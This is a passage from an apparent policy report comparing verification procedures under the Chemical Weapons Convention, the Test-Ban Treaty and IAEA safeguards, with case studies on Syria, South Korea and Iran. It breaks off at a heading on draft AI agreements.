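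Some of Syria's old explanations may still turn out to be true, because inspectors have yet to match the weapons and documents to the individual issues. At the Security Council in June, France said that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. Russia, Assad's former ally, objected that the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame very quickly. Russia's objection has some merit, since finding a rocket does not identify the official who hid it. Inspectors may learn that from the documents, and the Syrian authorities have detained 18 suspects.

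Ten years of questions had not uncovered these weapons, but they had produced a record of specific contradictions that probably helped the inspectors know what to look for once they had access. If the rules had forced the team to accept or reject each answer by a fixed date, it might have accepted some false answers because it couldn't prove they were false. The drawback of patience was that the weapons remained in a country at war, outside international control, for more than a decade.

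In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). By mid-October the Syrian government had handed over about 100,000 documents, the state news agency reported (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*, 2026). Inspectors had not yet visited a number of other sites that might have belonged to the programme.

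## The chemical weapons challenge inspection and why it has gone unused

A challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the accused state to let inspectors into a suspected site, whether or not the site has been declared. The clarification steps in the same article give no right of entry. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called challenge inspections the most significant aspect of the Convention.

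According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Nor had any member requested the other formal inquiry, an investigation of alleged use. The Secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own, as the Director-General told the OPCW's Council in October 2025.

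The challenge inspection procedure is fast on paper and very hard for other governments to block, so its voting rules and deadlines explain little of why it has gone unused. Governments seem to hold back mainly because an inspection that found nothing would help the accused state. They have also found easier ways to send inspectors to countries willing to admit them.

### From request to report

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It names the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site and the obligation it thinks the other state has broken, and provides the information behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel, which preserves some surprise even if news of the request leaks.

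The time limits come from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention and from Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

| Time limit | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after the request | The Director-General acknowledges it. |
| 12 hours after the Council receives the request | The Council loses its chance to block the inspection. |
| At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive at the point of entry | The Director-General sends the request and the location to the accused state. |
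| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording all vehicles that leave the site. |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the boundary that the asking state drew around the site, or proposes another that encloses all of it. |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they take over the monitoring of exits. |
| 72 hours after the inspectors reach the boundary | If the two sides still disagree, the host's boundary stands. |
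| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the boundary that the asking state requested. |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it. |
| 72 hours after the inspectors return to their office | They submit a preliminary report. |
| 20 days after the inspection | The host receives a draft of the final report and can ask for the removal of unrelated secrets. |
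| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report, which goes to all members. |

A host that uses all the time allowed can therefore keep inspectors out of an undeclared building for 120 hours after learning which site they want to see. At a declared chemical plant the limit is about 39 hours, because the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours of arriving and the briefing there can last at most three hours. Tucker reports that the US Defense Department regarded the 108 hours after arrival as an absolute right, but others disputed this.

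The exit rules should stop a host from using those days to remove evidence, but they have gaps. At first the host keeps its own traffic records, which the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. Once the inspectors reach the boundary, they log and film the traffic themselves and can check departing lorries, within limits negotiated with the host. They may not search people or private cars, so documents could easily leave in somebody's bag, though a production vessel or several tonnes of chemicals would be much harder to remove. The inspectors can also take air and soil samples in a 50-metre strip around the site.

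The final report covers the facts and how well the host cooperated. The Council then reviews the report and considers whether there was a violation and whether the request was abusive. Tucker says a finding of abuse would need a two-thirds majority.

### Votes to block and votes to approve

The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, agree within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The requesting state and the accused state cannot vote, but the threshold stays at 31 even if both have seats. In that case, nine of the other 39 members could allow the inspection to go ahead by voting against the block, abstaining or not attending. Tucker notes that many delegates worked from Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from their governments, in time. Such delays help the requesting state.

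The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, has the opposite rule. Article IV allows an inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council vote for it, so 22 members could block one by not voting. The Council has 96 hours to decide.

This difference matters because many governments avoid taking sides. In the OPCW Council's 2018 vote on the Salisbury poisoning, 17 members abstained. That many abstentions would be more than enough to stop the Council from blocking a challenge inspection, but under the test-ban treaty they would have the same effect as 17 votes against an inspection.

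The test-ban treaty also has a consultation clause. Members should first try to clear up a concern among themselves, though neither this treaty nor the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to do so before requesting an inspection. A state that receives a question has 48 hours to answer it, compared with ten days under the Convention. If the Council approves an inspection, the team must arrive within six days of the request. It can then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more.

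Requiring a vote to approve an inspection suits nuclear tests better than it would suit chemical weapons. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations would usually give all members the same seismic data before they voted, and an underground explosion leaves a cavity and radioactive gases that nobody can remove. Suspicion about a chemical plant is more likely to rest on one government's intelligence, and the evidence is easier to move. The drawback of the blocking rule is that a hostile government could have inspectors sent to a rival's laboratory on a weak pretext. The main protection against this is the Council's review for abuse, which comes only after the visit.

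### What inspectors would get to see

Inside the site, the inspectors and the host negotiate managed access to each place. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. It may cover equipment, restrict the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the Convention's control lists, or ask the inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings or rooms at random.

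These restrictions could hide a great deal. In the fictional case that Tucker's workshop discussed, the host offered access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If the forbidden work occupied a single room, the inspectors would have had one chance in three of seeing it. Several participants thought the inspectors should have walked past all 15 rooms with the doors open and then chosen five. Similarly, the software that protects trade secrets during chemical analysis, at its strictest setting, reports only whether a sample contains any of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The analyst cannot see which chemical it found or tell whether the machine is working properly.

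By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States had held practice inspections. The British government held them at its own sites and concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access, provided the staff prepared carefully. It also found that inspectors became suspicious of hosts who were too helpful.

The trials also ran into practical problems. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. During a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on lorries carrying drums. In a British exercise, the hosts confined the requesting state's observer to a small room because the person playing the part had a list of intelligence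 to collect. The observer called a press conference and accused the hosts of concealment.

The trials used teams of about ten people, but the workshop assumed that a large industrial complex would need 30. The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site. The OPCW has kept up its training since then, and 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

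The inspectors might still have trouble getting to a site on time. At the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry and 20 had not given the OPCW usable information about visas, although the Convention requires both. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly.

### Why the United States has not asked to inspect Iran

The United States has accused Iran of violating the Convention for more than two decades without requesting an inspection, so the case is a good test of the usual explanations for why challenge inspections go unused. In 2022 the State Department found that Iran had failed to declare chemical weapons it sent to Libya during the Libya–Chad war of 1978 to 1987, all of its riot-control agents, and all of its production facilities, according to the text reprinted in Iran Watch's *Compliance With the Convention on the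 Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2022). In 2018 the US ambassador to the OPCW, Kenneth Ward, told members that Iran had not reported a plant for filling aerial bombs, according to The Algemeiner's *US Ambassador* (2018).

The State Department was also concerned that Iran was turning drugs into weapons. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026), a memo for a think tank that favours tougher action against Iran, describes the drugs as mainly anaesthetics, which attackers would spread as a fine spray. Iran denies all the charges.

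Fear of exposing intelligence could explain why no government has requested an inspection of some sites, but it probably doesn't explain why there have been no requests at all. Whatever a government tells the Council will probably leak, and inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look. Naming a particular building might therefore expose an informant. But the Convention sets no standard of proof, and the requesting state need not reveal its sources. It can cite press reports in the request and have its observer brief the inspectors in confidence. Some information is also already public, as the United States has published a good deal about Iran's alleged programme.

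A better explanation is that states fear an inspection would find nothing. Tucker's experts thought that a violator would refuse to open a building full of chemical munitions, because refusal would do it less political harm than discovery. The most that inspectors could realistically hope for was "a whiff of cordite". Iran already cites its routine inspections as proof of innocence. The *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), from its OPCW delegation, says that hundreds of them have confirmed that its chemical activities are peaceful. Routine inspections cover declared sites, so they are weak evidence about hidden ones. A challenge inspection that found nothing would give an accused state a much stronger defence.

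Inspectors might well find nothing in Iran even if the American charges are true. The weapons for Libya left Iran decades ago, and undeclared riot-control agents could be in any police warehouse. Research on anaesthetics for weapons could look much like medical research. Fentanyl, the drug Israel says Iran has worked on, is not on the Convention's control lists, so sample analysis that tests only for listed chemicals would miss it. The bomb-filling plant seems the most promising target, if the United States knows where it is and anything is left there.

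Iran could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the United States. In its 2025 statement, Iran accused the United States of developing "chemical non-lethal agents" and turning them into weapons. The United States has been a reluctant host. Tucker reports that briefings for practice inspections at American military sites tended to be as uninformative as possible. American officials would need a criminal warrant if the owner of a private site refused entry. But the British trials suggest that a well-prepared site can protect its secrets, and the Council would review a retaliatory request for abuse. Retaliation would be a nuisance, but it is a weak reason not to request an inspection of a suspected weapons programme.

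The stigma of requesting an inspection probably matters more to governments that want good relations with the accused state. The United States regularly accuses Iran in public, so it is unlikely to be holding back to spare Iran embarrassment. It may worry more about how other members would react, especially if the inspectors found nothing. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, complained that some members treated a challenge inspection as an abuse of political power.

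Members have also found less risky substitutes. The OPCW has sent special missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. A state that thinks it has been attacked with chemicals can invite inspectors for a technical assistance visit, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning. Members relied on consent in Syria too, which Trapp attributes partly to fear of the political risks. These arrangements explain much of why members have not used challenge inspections elsewhere, but they depend on a willing host, whereas a challenge inspection is meant for a government that would not invite inspectors.

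Some governments have bombed suspected sites instead. In June 2025 Israel destroyed Iran's Shahid Meisami research complex, where it said Iran was developing fentanyl-based munitions. Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so it could not request an inspection, but the United States could have. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict*, military operations in Iran may complicate any on-site assessment of the damage.

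The United States and its allies struck Syrian sites in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. An air strike can stop work at a site, but it may destroy the evidence. It also leaves other governments to rely on what the states that launched it say was there.

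### Deterrence and disuse

The right to request a challenge inspection might deter violations even though it has gone unused. A government considering a secret weapons plant has to consider that inspectors could arrive within days, which might persuade it to keep the plant small or not build it. Nobody can measure this effect, because plans abandoned in secret leave no public record.

The limited evidence suggests that the right to request a challenge inspection has weakened as a deterrent. Syria kept dozens of bombs and rockets at undeclared sites, although any member could have demanded access to them. The threat of inspection works only if violators believe that someone will carry it out. The United States has accused Iran of violations for two decades without requesting an inspection, so Iran has little reason to expect one.

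Disuse also makes the first request harder to make. By 2002, only five years after the convention took effect, Tucker's experts thought a request was long overdue. They wanted one or two inspections a year so that requests would stop seeming extraordinary, but they also thought that a request without real grounds could do as much damage as no requests at all. By then people expected the first challenge inspection to expose a clear violation. This encourages governments to wait for a perfect case, and waiting raises expectations further.

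The inspectorate is also short of money. Challenge inspections had no separate budget in 2002, so each one would have taken funds from routine work. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. Stricker and Gregory Koblentz wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* that the organization had already spent its emergency reserve and might have to cancel inspections. Before filing a request, a state can ask the Director-General to confirm that the Secretariat can act on it immediately. The shortage might prevent the Director-General from giving that assurance.

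## IAEA complementary access and how three nuclear anomalies ended

Governments usually grant IAEA requests for complementary access under an Additional Protocol. Inspectors don't need a particular suspicion to make a request, so it carries much less stigma than a challenge inspection.

Three cases under the IAEA's procedures ended very differently. In 2004 South Korea admitted to secret experiments and received only a reprimand. In 2023 inspectors found uranium particles close to weapons grade at Iran's Fordow plant, and the agency accepted Iran's explanation within a few months. Iran never credibly explained uranium traces at other, undeclared sites. In June 2025, six years after the first questions about those traces, the agency's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since.

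### From a question to a Board finding

The rules come from two templates. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, or INFCIRC/540, adds more information and more access. The version for the European Union's members, the IAEA's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998), follows the model closely. For a state that has accepted both, the escalation ladder looks like this:

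1. The agency asks the state to amplify or clarify something in its reports or declarations. Neither text sets a general deadline for the answer.
2. If a question or inconsistency remains, the agency can request complementary access. It gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours or less if inspectors are already working at the site. The notice is in writing and states the reason for the visit and what the inspectors plan to do.
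3. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, including its explanations, it can seek a special inspection, which may cover further locations. The two sides must consult at once, and the agency needs the state's agreement to the extra access. A dispute about this can go to the Board or to arbitration.
4. If action by the state is "essential and urgent", the Board can call on it to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending.
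5. The Board can find that the agency cannot confirm that all safeguarded nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. It may then report the state to the UN Security Council. Before acting, it must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

The Board can take the last step without proof that the state diverted anything, solely because the state kept inspectors from doing their work. Under the agency's founding Statute, the Board can also find that a state has not complied with its obligations. The 35-member Board can make either finding by majority vote, so a state cannot veto a finding about itself the way Russia or the United States could in their bilateral commissions.

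Inspectors' rights on a complementary access visit depend on the location. On the site of a declared nuclear facility, the state must let them into any building. At other places it has declared, such as a private enrichment laboratory that uses no nuclear material, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means. The agency can also choose a location the state has not declared, where inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples, for instance by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. If the results do not settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors.

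### A chance to explain first

Under Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, the agency must give a state an opportunity to clarify a question or inconsistency, normally before requesting access. It may request access first if it considers that delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, for example because someone could remove the evidence. In either case, it "shall not draw any conclusions" until the state has had that opportunity.

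This rule separates two decisions that other procedures tend to combine. Inspectors can hurry to a building because a lorry is about to leave, but the agency must still hear the state's explanation before it decides what the lorry's cargo meant. A state with an innocent explanation therefore has less reason to fear a quick visit. The rule also protects the agency from embarrassing mistakes, since a plant's operator often knows about a fault or clerical error that inspectors could not guess.

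Article 4.d guarantees the state an opportunity to answer but does not require it to do so. Nor does it specify how long the agency must wait or how many unconvincing answers it must hear. The agency has to decide that itself, which is easy if the state cooperates but very awkward otherwise.

The protocol is stricter about what the agency must tell the state after a visit. The agency must report what its inspectors did within 60 days, including what they did about any question it had raised, and must share the results within 30 days of establishing them. It reports its overall conclusions once a year, so a state should already know about an unresolved question before it affects those conclusions.

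### An ordinary visit

Under Article 4 of the Additional Protocol, the IAEA selects some places to check for undeclared nuclear material or activities. It may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state has declared under the protocol. Inspectors don't need an anomaly to request access, so a request does not imply that anyone suspects the state. They also make these visits in many countries. According to the IAEA, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024.

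The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). This figure combines complementary access with routine inspections and checks of facility designs. Complementary access is a small part of the total, probably no more than a couple of hundred visits a year. The IAEA still has far more practice with it than the OPCW has with challenge inspections.

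An IAEA guide for national authorities (2014) describes how complementary access visits go. At one research reactor, during the opening meeting on the second day of a design check, an inspector gave two hours' written notice that the agency wanted to look at waste buildings, take photographs and interview staff. At another location, the plant's security officers escorted the inspectors and reviewed the photographs with them afterwards. A remote uranium mine gets more than 24 hours' notice because somebody has to charter an aircraft.

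In one case from the guide, inspectors asked to see a building on a nuclear site and the operator had no key. The building belonged to the country's space ministry, which was in a distant city and sent staff there twice a year. A locked building that nobody can open within the notice period looks suspicious. The national authority put an official with the key on a plane, while an inspector went to the building to make sure that nothing changed there. The official arrived too late in the day, so the agency sealed every way in, and the inspectors returned the next morning. They achieved what they had come for, and all sides then discussed how to arrange access in future. The seals mattered most, because they prevented anyone with something to hide from benefiting from the delay.

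The agency has a similar routine for missing data. Its cameras and sensors at nuclear plants send regular signals to Vienna to show that they are working. If a signal fails to arrive:

1. The agency immediately contacts the national authority, which asks the plant operator to check the equipment.
2. The operator looks at the server's screen and status light and resets it if necessary.
3. If that fails, the operator checks the modem and the cables.
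4. The national authority asks the agency whether the signal has come back. The case closes when the agency confirms that it has.

Overheated or old servers and worn-out cables usually cause these problems, and resetting the server or modem solves most of them. The equipment stores its data while communications are down and sends them later, so a broken connection need not leave a gap in the record. This routine is a good model for the lowest step of a clarification procedure because the people closest to the fault fix it and the verifier decides when the problem is over.

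### Special inspections and the reach of the older agreements

A special inspection implies that the state's own information is inadequate, which is much closer to an accusation. The agency has used this power very rarely. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after the fall of its communist government, to look into an old plutonium experiment. The agency made its best-known request to North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

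North Korea had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more than once. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from this work, which could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea called them military sites and kept the inspectors out, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

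The procedure exposed the problem, but it also produced a crisis within weeks, and later Directors General have been reluctant to use it again. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, inspectors visited the site once and found uranium particles. Syria refused further visits, but the agency never requested a special inspection, and the Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011 without one. The remaining questions stayed open until a new Syrian government's cooperation allowed the agency to report them resolved, as Radio Farda reported in September 2026.

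The agency and some governments have also long disagreed about how much it may investigate in a state without an Additional Protocol. INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". The agency reads this as including undeclared material, which would allow it to check that a state's declarations are complete as well as accurate. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner and some governments have argued that the agency's mandate covers only the material a state declares.

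The critics can cite a good deal of the text. Routine inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and to records, and the agency must ask for only the minimum information it needs. But the provision on special inspections lets the agency seek access to additional locations when a state's explanations are inadequate, which would be an odd power if it had to accept the state's list of locations. The agency seems to have the better argument about purpose, and its Board endorsed that reading in the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden while they were visiting its declared facilities.

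The critics are closer to the truth about the means. A right to check for undeclared material is of limited use if inspectors cannot readily go where it might be. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) starts its account in 1991, the year of the Iraqi discoveries. The IAEA acknowledged that some of the measures it wanted after Iraq required additional legal authority, which the Model Additional Protocol gives it in each state that accepts the protocol.

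### South Korea's experiments, 2004

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004 and obliged it to declare much more of its nuclear research. In August the government told the IAEA that scientists at the state atomic research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, which is 0.7 percent in natural uranium and usually about 90 percent in weapons. The scientists had made about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to about 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most.

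More came out over the next few weeks. In 1982, scientists at a research reactor in Seoul had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The institute had also produced roughly 150 kilograms of uranium metal in the 1980s without declaring it, and some of it was later used in the laser experiments.

The experiments produced very little weapons-usable material. The agency's benchmark for the amount someone might need for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The laser experiments yielded about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of that. For plutonium the benchmark is eight kilograms, more than 10,000 times what the scientists had separated in 1982. Still, a laboratory that enriches even a tiny amount of uranium to 77 percent learns something useful about making weapons material.

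The South Korean government said that a few scientists had acted out of curiosity and without its knowledge. This was plausible for such small experiments, but there were reasons to doubt it. The head of the institute had reportedly approved the laser work. South Korea had also refused agency requests to visit its laser laboratories in 2002 and 2003, when it was not yet obliged to accept such visits. In the 1970s, it had run a secret weapons programme until the United States pressed it to stop.

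After the admission, South Korea let inspectors visit the laboratories, take samples and talk to the scientists. The inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern" in a summary by its chair. It also noted that the quantities were not significant and welcomed South Korea's cooperation. It did not find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. By 2008 the agency was confident enough to conclude that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

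Legally, the Board was too lenient with South Korea, which had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring either. Nobody disputed the facts. Pierre Goldschmidt, who then headed the agency's safeguards department, later criticized the failure to find South Korea in non-compliance. Earlier in 2004 the Board had found Libya in non-compliance, even though Libya had also confessed and opened its sites. The Board praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only, and it could have done much the same with South Korea.

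Libya's case was far more serious because it had bought centrifuges and a weapon design. But the size of a breach should affect the response more than the finding of whether a breach occurred. The lenient treatment of an American ally also made it easy for Iran, whose own undeclared work was before the Board at the time, to allege double standards. The Board's decision did little practical harm, because the experiments had stopped and inspectors got the access they needed.

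### The particles at Fordow, 2023

Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021, so inspectors could no longer use complementary access there (IAEA, 2024). They still had their rights under the safeguards agreement at declared plants, including Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom.

On 21 January 2023 inspectors arrived at Fordow unannounced. They saw that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate isotopes, without telling the agency. The next day they took samples where the enriched product comes out. The samples contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared that it was enriching to 60 percent at the plant.

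The evidence was ambiguous. Iran might have tried out production close to weapons grade, or the particles might have come from an accident, since enrichment can briefly overshoot its target while operators start up a set of centrifuges or change the cylinder that feeds it. Swipe samples can pick up microscopic particles, so even a very short overshoot could leave a trace. Iran gave the second explanation, attributing the particles to unintended fluctuations when it began making 60 percent uranium at Fordow in November 2022 or when it replaced a feed cylinder.

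The news leaked in February, before the agency had reported to its Board. Director General Rafael Grossi went to Tehran in early March and said afterwards that Iran had not accumulated material at the higher level. Iran also agreed to more frequent inspections at Fordow. At the end of May the agency told its Board that the information Iran had provided was "not inconsistent" with its explanation, and that it had no further questions at that stage.

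The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused the agency of capitulating to Iran. He had a point about the standard of proof, because "not inconsistent" is a weak test. A short deliberate trial could have left the same particles and no stockpile, and the agency did not claim to have ruled that out. But its inspectors visited the plant regularly and could compare Iran's account with the declared operations and the material they measured. Iran would also have had to produce any useful quantity at 83.7 percent in a plant that inspectors were now visiting more often.

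The inspectors' other discovery at Fordow was much less ambiguous. Iran had substantially changed how the centrifuges worked without giving the agency the required notice, and the agency treated this as a failure to meet Iran's reporting obligations. The agency was right to handle this separately from the particles, because an accepted explanation for them did not excuse the missing notification.

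### Uranium traces at undeclared sites

The longest of the three cases began in 2019. The IAEA had information, some of it from an archive Israel had taken from Tehran the year before, about possible nuclear work at four places Iran had never declared. It asked Iran about them under Article 69 of the safeguards agreement and Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, and shared the details behind its questions (IAEA, 2025).

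Inspectors used complementary access to visit three of the four places. They went to Turquzabad in 2019 and found uranium particles. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more sites, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for months, arguing that it did not have to answer allegations based on the work of a hostile intelligence service. In June the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and Iran let the inspectors in after Grossi visited Tehran in August. They found particles at both sites. Iran had demolished the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, in the early 2000s, so the agency saw little point in visiting it.

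In a statement to the Board in June 2025, the IAEA's Director General described the particles from all three visits as "man-made", which means that natural uranium ore could not account for them. They might have come from contaminated equipment moved from a declared site, or from secret work. Tracing the source required Iran's help because little evidence remained at the sites. Iran proposed various explanations over the years, including that saboteurs might have contaminated the sites.

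The IAEA closed the question about Marivan in May 2023, in the same report that dealt with the Fordow particles. Iran said another country had once operated a mine and laboratory there, and the agency accepted this as a possible source of the uranium. It did not withdraw its assessment that Iran had also used the site for explosives-related tests. So the agency could stop asking about the uranium without endorsing the rest of Iran's account.

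The Varamin and Turquzabad cases stayed open. When Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021, the agency lost the complementary access it had used to find the particles. In September 2024 the IAEA (2024) reported that it had been unable to conduct such access in Iran for more than three and a half years. That November the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 31 May 2025, concluded that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency assessed that the three places were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

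On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. It based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully on undeclared material and activities. It did not find that Iran was building a weapon, and it deferred a report to the Security Council. Iran had faced questions for six years by then, which gave it ample opportunity to explain.

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June, according to a November 2025 IAEA report of the same title. Iran accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. Israel had almost certainly planned the operation well before the vote, and its stated reasons went far beyond old particles. Grossi said a few days into the war that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. The timing still did damage, because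 a state that sees bombs fall a day after a non-compliance finding will find it harder to believe that the procedure is a way to avoid conflict.

### The missing uranium, 2025 and 2026

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. They also created a much larger anomaly than the one the Board had voted on, because Iran has not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium survived or where it is. Before the war Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, according to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

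Some of the uranium may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some of it for safekeeping or to use in weapons. Satellites cannot determine where it is, because the material would fit into a modest number of containers. After the strikes, the IAEA asked for a special report on the enriched uranium and updated descriptions of the damaged plants (IAEA, 2026). The agency aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of such material within about a month.

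On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. The warning is close to the wording that INFCIRC/153 sets for a Board finding. Iran replied on 2 February that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable, according to a June IAEA report (2026). A second war broke out on 28 February, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again.

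Iran and the United States created a brief opening in June by signing an interim accord that provided for 60 days of talks. Grossi said that Iran could not comply with the accord unless the agency had access, and that inspectors would first check whether their old seals were intact. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had said two days earlier that Iran had no plans to let them in. At the Board's meeting that month, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency had been unable to draw a conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. The older questions also remained unresolved.

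By November little had changed. Grossi encouraged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). In the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)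 by the state broadcaster PressTV.

Iran's security concern is reasonable, since a precise report of where its uranium is could help someone bomb it. But the safeguards rules already cover this kind of situation. Under INFCIRC/153, a state may conclude that "unusual circumstances" require greater limits on access, but it must then promptly agree on arrangements that still let the agency do its job. Iran could have proposed a visit to one site at a time, or a sealed declaration that inspectors would open only on arrival. Refusing to report anything for a year and a half goes well beyond what that clause allows.

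### Why the cases ended differently

The most useful comparison is between Iran's own cases. In May 2023 the agency stopped asking about the particles at Fordow and Marivan, while the questions about Varamin and Turquzabad stayed open. The government and its long record of concealment were the same in each case. That record probably made the agency more careful, but the agency still accepted an explanation when it fitted the evidence.

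Explanations were easier to accept where the agency could check them. At Fordow, inspectors took samples about two months after the event, while the machines were still running, and could return as often as they needed. South Korea offered access to its laboratories and to the people who had done the work. At Varamin and Turquzabad, the activities had taken place years earlier, and the buildings or equipment were gone. An honest Iranian government might have struggled to account for every particle, but it could have produced records and witnesses from the old programme. Iran denied that the programme had existed, which ruled out most of the explanations the agency would have found credible.

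Access mattered, but it did not settle a case by itself. Iran eventually let inspectors into both Varamin and Turquzabad, where they found particles that Iran then failed to explain. Its months of refusal in 2020 also reduced trust. South Korea had refused visits too, but it volunteered the facts before inspectors had established them, and that seems to have changed how the Board saw what followed.

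Politics had the most influence at the Board, where governments vote. The agency's staff described South Korea's failures plainly, and the Board chose a mild response for a cooperative country with powerful allies. Iran was on poor terms with Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which proposed the 2025 resolution. They could propose a finding that year because the agency still had no credible answer to questions it had first asked in 2019. Those unanswered questions, rather than politics, had kept the case open.

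## What draft AI agreements say about ambiguous findings

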